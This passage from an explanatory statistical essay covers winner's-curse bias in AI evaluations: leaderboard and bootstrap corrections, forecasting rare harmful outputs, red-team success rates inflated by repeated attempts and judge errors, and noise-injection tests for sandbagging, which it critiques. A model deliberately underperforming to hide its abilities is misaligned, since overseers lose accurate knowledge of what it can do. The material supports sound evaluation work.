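The same share applies to the winner. The auditor chooses it by measured scores alone, so once its score is known, the fact that it won adds no information about its luck. The winner of *N* trials leads the average by *m*(*N*) × √(*s*² + *e*²), where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal values, 2.51 for 100 trials. Multiplying this lead by the noise share gives the expected overstatement:

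*m*(*N*) × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

If the trials are all equally good, *s* is zero and the overstatement is *e* × *m*(*N*), as before. If they differ greatly, the overstatement approaches zero. Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

Suppose the true effects of the auditor's 100 sentences average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 questions per trial, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, so on average 25/(9 + 25), or about 74%, of the winning sentence's measured effect is noise.

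| Questions per trial | Winner's average lead | Part due to noise | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 1,600 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 6.9 |

Asking more questions per sentence lowers the reported gain but raises the real one, because the auditor is more likely to pick a good sentence. Trying more sentences raises both gains by the same proportion, so the share due to noise stays the same. With 1,000 sentences and 100 questions each, the winner would lead by 18.9 points, of which 5.0 would be real, and noise would still make up 74% of the lead.

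The best of the 100 sentences has a true effect of 7.5 points on average, nearly twice that of the one the auditor picks. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two kinds of winner's curse in *Valuing Winners*. The auditor's 14.6 points overstate the effect of the chosen sentence by 10.8 points and the effect of the best sentence by 7.1. The difference between these errors is the regret, the amount lost by choosing the wrong sentence. An auditor who describes one particular altered model needs to correct the larger error.

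The formula can fail when the true effects are far from normally distributed. Adding random noise to a model's weights, for example, may ruin many of the copies. The ruined copies increase *s*², so the formula treats too much of the winner's lead as real improvement, even though they are no evidence that any copy improved. A single change that unlocks a hidden ability causes the opposite error. If one sentence raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and 99 others have no effect, *s*² is only about 9, and the formula would reduce a score of 80% to about 58%.

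### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested this arithmetic in the self-improvement loops whose final scores were up to 20 points too high. Each loop used the same selection questions for 20 rounds. In every round, the model saw four of its mistakes and then wrote four new versions. The tasks included sorting questions by type, classifying messages from bank customers and solving school math problems.

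In the main study, for which Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance, loops with 16 selection questions raised their scores on bank messages by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6. The overstatement persisted when a newer model started from instructions that were already good. Across the four runs planned for each task, reported scores for loops with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 points on question sorting, while real accuracy fell by 2.2. On bank messages, reported scores rose by an average of 14.1 points and real accuracy did not change.

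All four rewrites face the same questions and the same current instructions, so they share some of their error. As with any trials that share a baseline, only the remaining, private noise affects which one wins, so the expected overstatement is

*m*(*N*) × *e*ₚ² / √(*s*² + *e*ₚ²) + average shared error

where *e*ₚ² is the variance of the private noise, which made up 44% to 60% of the total in their experiments. The average shared error is zero on fresh questions. It still moves the reported gain up or down in any single comparison, and no amount of comparing the rewrites with each other will reveal it.

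Hu and Tang checked the formula on runs in which they had scored every rewrite on the 600 questions reserved for measuring real accuracy. They picked winners using a small part of those questions and measured the winners' real advantage on the rest. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the model and task. The normal formula predicted the real share with an average error of about 6 percentage points across all the set sizes they tried. Using the actual distribution of effects halved that error.

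The loops also kept a winner only if it beat the current instructions, which inflates results even when there is only one candidate. A rewrite that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise will still look better about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured effect will exceed its true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

Hu and Tang tried to remedy this with three stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. The first required a statistically significant improvement. The second, a Bayesian rule, used a pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much. The third chose the winner on half of the questions and required it to win again on the other half. In single decisions with 16 fresh questions, the Bayesian rule yielded 0.77 points more real accuracy per decision than accepting any apparent improvement.

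Over whole runs, none of the rules beat simple acceptance. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points lower, though chance could explain either difference. The significance test did much worse on question sorting, where it lost 7.4 points of real gain with one model and 12.3 with another. It accepted only three rewrites in 16 runs, so it blocked good changes along with bad ones.

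Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the questions may already make simple acceptance cautious, because once a lucky version is in place, later rewrites must beat its inflated score. They did not isolate this mechanism, and the failure of the three rules may not carry over to an audit, which usually makes one selection instead of twenty. But even a loop that chose the right rewrite every time would overstate its gain if it reported the score it used to choose.

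### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards select winners from far more candidates, but they usually test them on more questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. It ranked 173 entries, each a language model combined with software that lets it work on code. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that selection had inflated both scores by 0.9 percentage points and adjusted them to 78.3%.

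If all 173 entries were equally good and their results independent, luck would add about five points to the best score. The estimated effect is much smaller because few entries could realistically win and because all of them face the same problems, so their results are not independent. Luck inflates the best score more on small test sets. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a set of only 50 tasks.

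Even 0.9 points is large compared with the gains that set new records. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Those seven advances may still be real, because each earlier record was also the best of many scores, and some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. But the order at the top is uncertain. When Xu and colleagues resampled the problems, each of the tied leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26% of the time.

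### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation with a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated testing by drawing new samples from the questions a tester already has. In its name, *N* is the number of questions, not the number of trials, and *m* is a smaller number. The steps are:

1. Draw *m* of the *N* questions at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each question drawn.
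2. Score all the models on this sample and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full set from its score on the sample. The difference estimates how much luck helped it win.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), because small samples are noisier than the full test, and subtract the result from the leader's reported score.

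For SWE-bench Verified, drawing 268 of the 500 problems 5,000 times gave a correction of 1.12 points for first place alone. Two entries tied for first, so each received the average of the first- and second-place corrections, 0.9 points.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws a full *N* questions for each resample, fails when the leading models are equally good. Their measured scores differ by luck, but the bootstrap treats those scores as true abilities. A model that was lucky in the real test therefore starts every resample with an advantage and wins too often, so the bootstrap understates the role of chance in its result. A larger test does not fix this, because the accidental gaps between models and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

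Drawing fewer questions makes the resamples noisier, so the accidental gaps matter less. For two equally good models with normally distributed scores, drawing *m* of *N* questions recovers, on average, a fraction 1/√(1 + *m*/*N*) of the true inflation. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws all *N*, recovers 71%. Drawing 268 of 500 questions recovers 81%, and drawing 22 recovers 98%.

But noisy resamples can also hide a real difference. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% on 500 questions. The better model almost always scores higher, so the true inflation is less than 0.01 points. The method subtracted 0.18 points with 268 questions per resample and 0.82 with 41. But for models only half a point apart, smaller resamples gave a more accurate correction. The best choice of *m* depends on how close the top models' true accuracies are, which the tester does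 not know.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by randomly splitting each of the 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They used one half to choose a winner and estimate its inflation, and the other half to rescore it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Halving a benchmark makes selection effects larger, so errors on the full leaderboards should be smaller both before and after correction.

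### Choosing a remedy

Xu and colleagues also compared several corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every entry's true ability. The table gives the average error in the winner's score, in percentage points, and the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the error in either direction.

| Correction | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
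|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

The corrections improved the average much more than they improved any one estimate, because a method can remove the typical amount of luck without measuring how lucky a particular selected result was.

Shrinkage moves every measured effect towards the average by the fraction of its distance from the average that is estimated to be noise. It needs no new data, because the tester can estimate *s*² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured effects. It did little on the simulated leaderboards, probably because the 173 entries vary so widely that little of the leader's advantage is estimated to be noise, even though the leaders are nearly tied. Shrinkage also cannot remove an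 error that all the trials share. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, it cut the average overstatement of the gain from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the root-mean-square error was still 10.7. It corrected too much on question sorting, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks.

Sample splitting uses half of the questions to choose the winner and the other half to estimate its effect. The estimate is unbiased, but the choice is worse. In the numerical example above, choosing with 50 questions per sentence instead of 100 lowers the winner's average true effect from 3.9 points to 2.9. Cross-fitting uses every answer by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the estimates. But with many similar trials, the two halves will often produce different winners, and the average is then not an estimate of either one's effect. The version of splitting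 in the table avoids this by using all the questions to choose the winner and the splits only to estimate the inflation.

Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and no method was best in every case. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the chosen treatment's effect when the two treatments had similar effects. When the effects differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate worked best, because the better treatment usually scored higher and a correction mainly added error.

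Berman and colleagues also found that bootstraps with very small samples corrected far too much when the treatments were nearly equal, whereas Xu and colleagues found small samples most accurate in that case. This is probably because Berman and colleagues' listed procedure omits the rescaling in step 5. With seven participants drawn from 100, that omission would make the correction for equal treatments nearly four times too large.

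Overcorrection is a serious risk in a search for sandbagging, because the tester hopes to find one change that works far better than the rest. Shrinkage would reduce the score of the sentence that unlocked the ability from 80 to 58, hiding most of the recovered ability. If the tester instead retested that sentence on fresh items, which are questions that played no part in choosing it, it would score about 80 on average. A sentence that had only been lucky would score about 50 on the same test. Retesting on fresh items therefore works whether or not one change far outperforms the others, and the tester does not have to guess how the true effects are distributed.

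Fresh questions also take little extra computation, because only the winner and the unchanged model have to answer them. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh questions, which added a tenth to the computation for a loop with 16 selection questions. This removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain in their experiments, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred questions. The auditor's search uses 10,000 answers. Another 1,000 each from the winner and the unchanged model would increase that total by a fifth and give the gain a standard error of about two points.

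The auditor has to settle on the winner before looking at the fresh scores. Retesting the top five sentences on 400 fresh questions each and reporting the best score would again inflate the result, by up to three points. The fresh questions must also differ in content from the old ones. Hu and Tang separated their question-sorting items by identification number, but later found 12 questions in the held-out set whose exact text also appeared in the pool used for selection. Removing them did not change the main results.

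## When the maximum is the quantity one wants to know

When an auditor runs an unchanged model 100 times and keeps the best score, luck inflates that score, and the inflation would disappear in a retest on fresh items. Other maxima reflect real behavior that a retest would reproduce. Suppose one question in 100,000 makes a model give dangerous advice half the time, and all other questions are harmless. An evaluation with 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a 99% chance of missing every dangerous one. A service that answers a million questions a day will receive about ten dangerous ones daily and give dangerous advice about five times.

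The worst risk grows with the number of questions, as the best of many chance scores does, but here the growth is real. Shrinking the largest value towards the average is sensible when luck made it high, but in this case it would hide the danger the developer needs to find.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such risks from a small evaluation. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. They call the chance that a single response shows the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. It differs between queries even when none of them has yet produced a harmful answer. From these probabilities they define three measures of risk:

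- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of the *n* queries once.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query looks alarming. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of eliciting a harmful response, at least one harmful response is almost certain.

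To forecast the worst-query risk, they follow these steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

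Using the straight line means assuming the Gumbel case of the limit theorems, in which each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 queries, the top 1% begins at an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the top 0.1% at 0.1%. Between the two, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst query will have an elicitation probability of about 0.6% among 10,000 queries, 2% among 100,000 and 5% among a million.

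Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 queries for each topic, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the behaviour they measured was producing one fixed harmful sentence. A model's probability of producing a given sentence can be calculated exactly, so sampling luck did not inflate the maximum.

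The tail forecasts missed the true worst-query risk by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250 times. The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test, and the tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

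A fixed sentence is only one of many possible harmful answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the assumption that the worst query in the evaluation would remain the worst. The forecast predicted three-quarters of the cases in which the worst elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the evaluation to above 50% in the larger set.

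However, sampling makes the maximum depend partly on luck again. If all 10,000 queries had a true elicitation probability of 1%, the luckiest would probably produce six or seven harmful responses in 100. A tester can remove this error by sampling the leading queries again.

The method also worked on ordinary instructions. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each led a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the evaluation had exceeded 50%, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points.

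The line is fitted to only ten queries, so a different evaluation set can change the forecast considerably. The set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the relationship is linear. The forecasts have no error bars. Jones and colleagues tested them on sets at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation set, while real deployments can involve billions of queries. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, but real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to the model.

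### Measuring each query's risk

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of responses to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of responses needed.

They first showed that testing one response per question can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling finds. They put 313 harmful questions to five models and used a language model to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, the judge labeled it harmful on 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the judge labeled at least one harmful on 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

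Their cheaper method is importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each response by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy

The estimated risk is the total weight of the harmful responses divided by the number of responses, harmful or not. Suppose a tenth of the altered copy's responses are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Among 500 responses, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have had only a 5% chance of producing any harmful responses.

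Unlike an ordinary search for the most striking result, this method uses weights to correct for having searched where harm is common. The estimate is right on average if the altered copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the two models differ too much, a few responses carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues blended the two models to limit this problem. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

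They also found that risk depends heavily on wording. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was about one in eight million, but for the riskiest of 25 harmless-looking rewrites it was 28%. A rewrite could rank as the riskiest of 25 by luck, so they sampled new responses to the top-ranked rewrites. In 100 attempts per question, the original wording produced at least one harmful answer on 11% of the questions and the riskiest rewrite did so on 61%. Most of the increase therefore remained in the new samples, at least according to the same judge.

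To predict the worst query in an unseen set, Angell and colleagues use the distribution of a maximum. If *F*(*t*) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most *t*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *t* is

1 − *F*(*t*)^*n*

They split 7,725 rewrites at random, used 30% to estimate *F* and predicted the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were close, but this test was easier than forecasting for a real deployment because rewrites of the same question fell on both sides of the split. The method also does not extrapolate. If one of 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a 35% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. If none does, the formula gives zero for any number of new queries. Jones and colleagues can use their fitted line to predict risks beyond any in the evaluation, but only by assuming a shape for the tail.

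### One attempt or the best of many

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which they succeeded. Some make one attempt per request, while others make several hundred and count the request as a success if any attempt works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the two rates measure different things, and that comparing them does little to show which model is safer or which method is stronger.

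In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request and the older one had only one. If each attempt at a request independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

To convert one average rate into the other, the tester has to know how the chance of success varies between requests, which Jones et al. and Angell et al. measure. Suppose the single-attempt rate is 20%. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the best of 49 attempts also succeeds on 20% of requests. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the best of 49 succeeds on nearly all of them.

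Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they reran part of the comparison on Llama 2 models. When they made the answers more random, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose. It rose because more requests had at least a small chance of success, which adds up over 49 attempts.

They also repeated 160 unmodified requests 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best specialized method in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge. A study that counts the best of many attempts therefore needs a baseline with the same number of unmodified repetitions. Testers may also try many standard wordings and report the one with the highest success rate on the test requests. The winner's curse biases that rate upward, so it needs checking on new requests.

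### How a judge's errors accumulate

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is about 63%, the same as for the auditor's false alarms. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then appear to fail on nearly two-thirds of requests.

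| Judge's false positive rate | At least one false success in 100 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Keeping false successes below 5% of requests over 100 attempts requires a judge with a false positive rate below about one in 2,000. Errors accumulate more slowly if they cluster on the same requests. A judge that always misreads the answers to 1% of requests, and never errs on the others, produces false successes on 1% of requests however often the tester repeats them.

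Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single attempts the expected success rate is

(true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × true failure rate)

In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

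In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses to red-teaming that a judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%, though the paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. The researchers also multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful. One method that relied on many repeated attempts fell from the highest rate in the comparison to the lowest. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of the flagged responses. That sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had recognized, so it does not show how the four would do on all responses.

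Angell and colleagues used the same judge on 10,000 responses per question. At that scale, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one false success on 63% of questions. Their much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false positive rate was lower than that on Olmo's responses, but the rate may differ between models. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore hard to interpret unless people check the rare responses that the judge counted as successes.

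*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, ten flagged responses will include at least one truly harmful one 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because similar answers to the same request probably mislead a judge in similar ways. Still, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that success rates from repeated sampling often held up better than single-attempt rates after correcting for judge errors, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses.

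### What a clean result can show

Testers who find no harmful response still need to know how common harm could be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for independent trials. If the true harm rate is *p*, a test of *n* questions finds no harmful response with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to a clean result on 520 questions, the size of AdvBench, a widely used test set. The last column shows how many questions a test needs before a clean result reduces the odds of the stated harm rate, relative to a rate half as high, by a factor of ten.

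| True harm rate | Chance that 520 questions reveal no harm | Questions needed to cut that chance below 5% | Questions needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Existing test sets can therefore give good evidence against common harms but almost none against rare ones. 520 clean answers show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate on such questions is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

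Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 questions divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. Even a single failure divides them by about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean result barely changes the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. When the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower is half that, the two results shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. A confirmed failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out.

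These figures assume independent trials. An expert who asks 100 questions, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial. To repeat it, the expert must start again from scratch. A single search can still provide strong evidence if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed search divides those odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate alone does not make a test informative.

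Kaur's limits for fixed sets of questions apply to counts of harmful answers, not to forecasts from elicitation probabilities or to importance sampling.

### Where the trials come from and how to check the extremes

Measuring the maximum precisely does not help if the trials use the wrong questions. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of questions puts no limit on harm from another set without some assumption linking the two. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test questions resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This comparison does not show how well the test questions represent deliberate misuse, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such queries.

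One remedy is to draw the trials from conversations like those the model will have. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did this for four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and found that the simulated rates of misbehaviour predicted the rates in actual use. The researchers predicted the rates for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, and analysed the other three releases afterwards. Simulations started from public chat data were also informative, so outside researchers could use the approach without access to private conversations.

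Direct simulation produces too few examples when the behaviour is very rare, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Red-teaming finds extreme cases but does not show how common they are. Their method searches for extreme cases and estimates their probability. It draws prompts from a precisely defined distribution, keeps the most extreme fraction, generates new prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of those generated after three rounds show the target behaviour, the estimated probability of that behaviour is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

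Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, and also tested ten of them for repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, which the researchers had built artificially from another model's vocabulary. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

A forecast of the worst case needs trials from the relevant distribution and a check on each extreme result. Without the check, a judge's mistakes can be counted as rare failures. A verified failure from some other distribution still proves that the model can fail in that way, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter that failure.

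In a noise-injection test, the trials are altered copies of the model that no user will ever encounter. The best score among them matters only as a clue to what the unchanged model can do, not as a forecast, and only if a retest confirms it.

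## Noise-injection tests for deliberate underperformance

Tice and colleagues first posted the noise-injection test in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The test relies on noise disrupting a model's deliberate underperformance more than its ability.

The tester needs the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers, but no demonstrations of good work to train the model on. The tester also doesn't need to know how the model hides its ability.

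### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Measure the unchanged model's accuracy on a set of questions. This is the baseline.
2. Choose a noise strength σ. For each weight in the model, draw a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to the weight.
3. Measure the noised model's accuracy.
4. Repeat for strengths from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001.
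5. Go through the whole range five times with different random noise.
6. Divide the best accuracy of any noised model by the baseline. The result is the improvement ratio.

The range contains 100 strengths above zero, so five passes produce about 500 noised models, and the ratio uses only the best of them. Each model is a separate trial if the tester draws new noise at every strength, but the effective number of trials may be much smaller if each pass rescales a single noise vector.

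The ratio seldom falls below 1, because the weakest noise leaves the model almost unchanged. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. A classifier built to tell the two conditions apart was right 96.2% of the time.

### Comparing honest and sandbagging models

Both conditions went through the same search, so each had the same number of chances to produce a high score by luck. If sandbagging did not change how a model responds to noise, the two sets of ratios should look alike, but they did not overlap at all. This comparison is valid without extreme-value theory, even though every ratio is a maximum.

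An equal number of attempts does not guarantee equal luck, however, because the ratio divides by the baseline. Suppose noise has no effect on a model with true accuracy *p*, and the tester scores *N* copies on *n* fresh questions each. The best copy's average lead over the true accuracy is *m*(*N*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), as before. Dividing by *p* gives an expected ratio of about

1 + *m*(*N*) × √((1 − *p*)/(*pn*))

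The next table shows the average ratio for 500 copies, assuming the tester knows the true accuracy exactly.

| True accuracy | Average ratio, 100 questions | Average ratio, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.01 | 1.30 |
| 25% | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Sandbagging models have low baselines by design, so luck alone gives them higher ratios. On 1,000 questions, the ratio would average 1.08 for a model scoring 60% and 1.17 for one scoring 25%, even if noise affected neither. Luck cannot explain a ratio of 10.3, but it could account for part of the gap between 1.14 and 1.18. Comparing gains in percentage points would reduce this problem, though chance variation in a score is larger near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

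Tice and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method across pairs of models and benchmarks to limit the expected share of false positives among the results they reported. The method assumes that each pair's p-value is valid, so it cannot correct one that treats the best of 500 copies as one planned run. An auditor who applied it to a list of unadjusted best scores would still get far too many false alarms. Tice and colleagues' comparison of the two conditions avoids this problem because it takes the maximum in the same way for both.

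The classifier's 96.2% accuracy does not determine its false alarm rate. If half the test cases were honest, a 3.8% error rate could mean a false alarm rate anywhere from zero to 7.6%. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of both conditions, so its accuracy on a new kind of model depends on how closely that model resembles the examples.

### The claim that no honest baseline is needed

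Tice and colleagues also claim that auditors can use the signal without an honest version of the model for comparison. This would make the test far more useful, since an auditor who already had a version known to be honest could just measure its score. But the claim depends on noise hardly ever raising an honest model's best score. Gan and Isola found that random changes can make real improvements to honest models, and luck can raise the best score even when the changes don't improve the model.

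The table above estimates how much luck can add when every copy answers fresh questions. If all copies answer the same questions, and the unmodified model always gives the same answers, noise that changes no answers gives a ratio of exactly 1. Real noise does change some answers. Suppose it flips a tenth of the answers on a 100-question test, from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, with a different random selection flipped in each copy. The standard deviation of the score is then about 3.2 points. For a model that normally scores 50, the best of 500 copies would score nearly 60 on average, for a ratio of about 1.19. That is above every ratio Tice and colleagues reported for honest models and just above their lowest ratio for a sandbagging model, even though the noise does not raise or lower the model's score on average.

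A fixed cut-off between 1.14 and 1.18 would therefore be strict for an accurate model on a long test and lenient for a weak one on a short test. The best score also tends to rise with the number of noised copies. Tice and colleagues show curves for up to 100 seeds, each of which starts a different series of random numbers. If every seed covered all 100 strengths, there would be 10,000 noised models. The best of 10,000 independent scores is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.04 for the best of 500. The 1.14 is itself the largest ratio from a limited set of honest models, so it would probably rise as researchers tested more of them.

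#### Scores below chance

A different problem arises when a model scores worse than guessing. On questions with four options, random answers are right 25% of the time. Suppose noise randomises a share *d* of the answers and leaves the rest alone. Accuracy then becomes

(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* / 4

More of this kind of damage lowers accuracy on average if *p* is above 25% and raises it if *p* is below 25%. A model that starts at 5% will reach 25%, five times its original score, once the noise has destroyed its ability to choose between the options.

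Luck then adds to the gain. If all 500 copies guess at random on 100 fresh questions, the best will get about 39 right on average. That is 3.9 times a baseline of 10%, even though none of the copies has shown any knowledge of the subject.

The ratio of 10.3 must have come from a baseline below 10%, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. That baseline is well below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. To show that noise recovered an ability, the tester has to demonstrate either that the noised model scores better than the best of 500 guessers or that one chosen copy beats 25% on fresh items.

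A score far below chance is suspicious even without noise, because a model that consistently avoids the right answer must have some information about which answer is right. A guessing model would get ten or fewer of 100 questions right only about once in 7,000 tests. But this reasoning assumes that every response is a valid choice. An honest model can also score near zero if the grading program rejects most of its answers because of their format, and noise that disturbs the format may then raise its score several times over. The auditor can rule this out by counting the rejected answers separately.

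### Thirty questions and two perfect scores

Tice and colleagues' most striking result came from Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. They tested it in a setting where it underperformed without being told to, which is closer to the behaviour auditors worry about than underperformance on instruction. The unchanged model answered 20 of 30 questions correctly, while two noised copies answered all 30 correctly.

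To see whether luck could explain this, suppose the tester runs 500 copies, that noise changes nothing, and that every answer is independently correct with probability 2/3. One copy gets all 30 right with probability (2/3)^30, or about one in 190,000. At least one of the 500 does so with probability

1 − (1 − (2/3)^30)^500

which is about 0.3%. Two or more perfect scores would occur about once in 300,000 such tests. A best score of 27 or more would be quite normal, with a probability of 81%. The ratio would then be at least 1.35, well above the range Tice and colleagues found for honest models.

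But a score of 20 out of 30 is a rough measurement of accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 20 or lower about 6% of the time, and 500 copies of it would produce at least one perfect score nearly half the time.

| True accuracy | Baseline of 20 or lower | At least one perfect score in 500 | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
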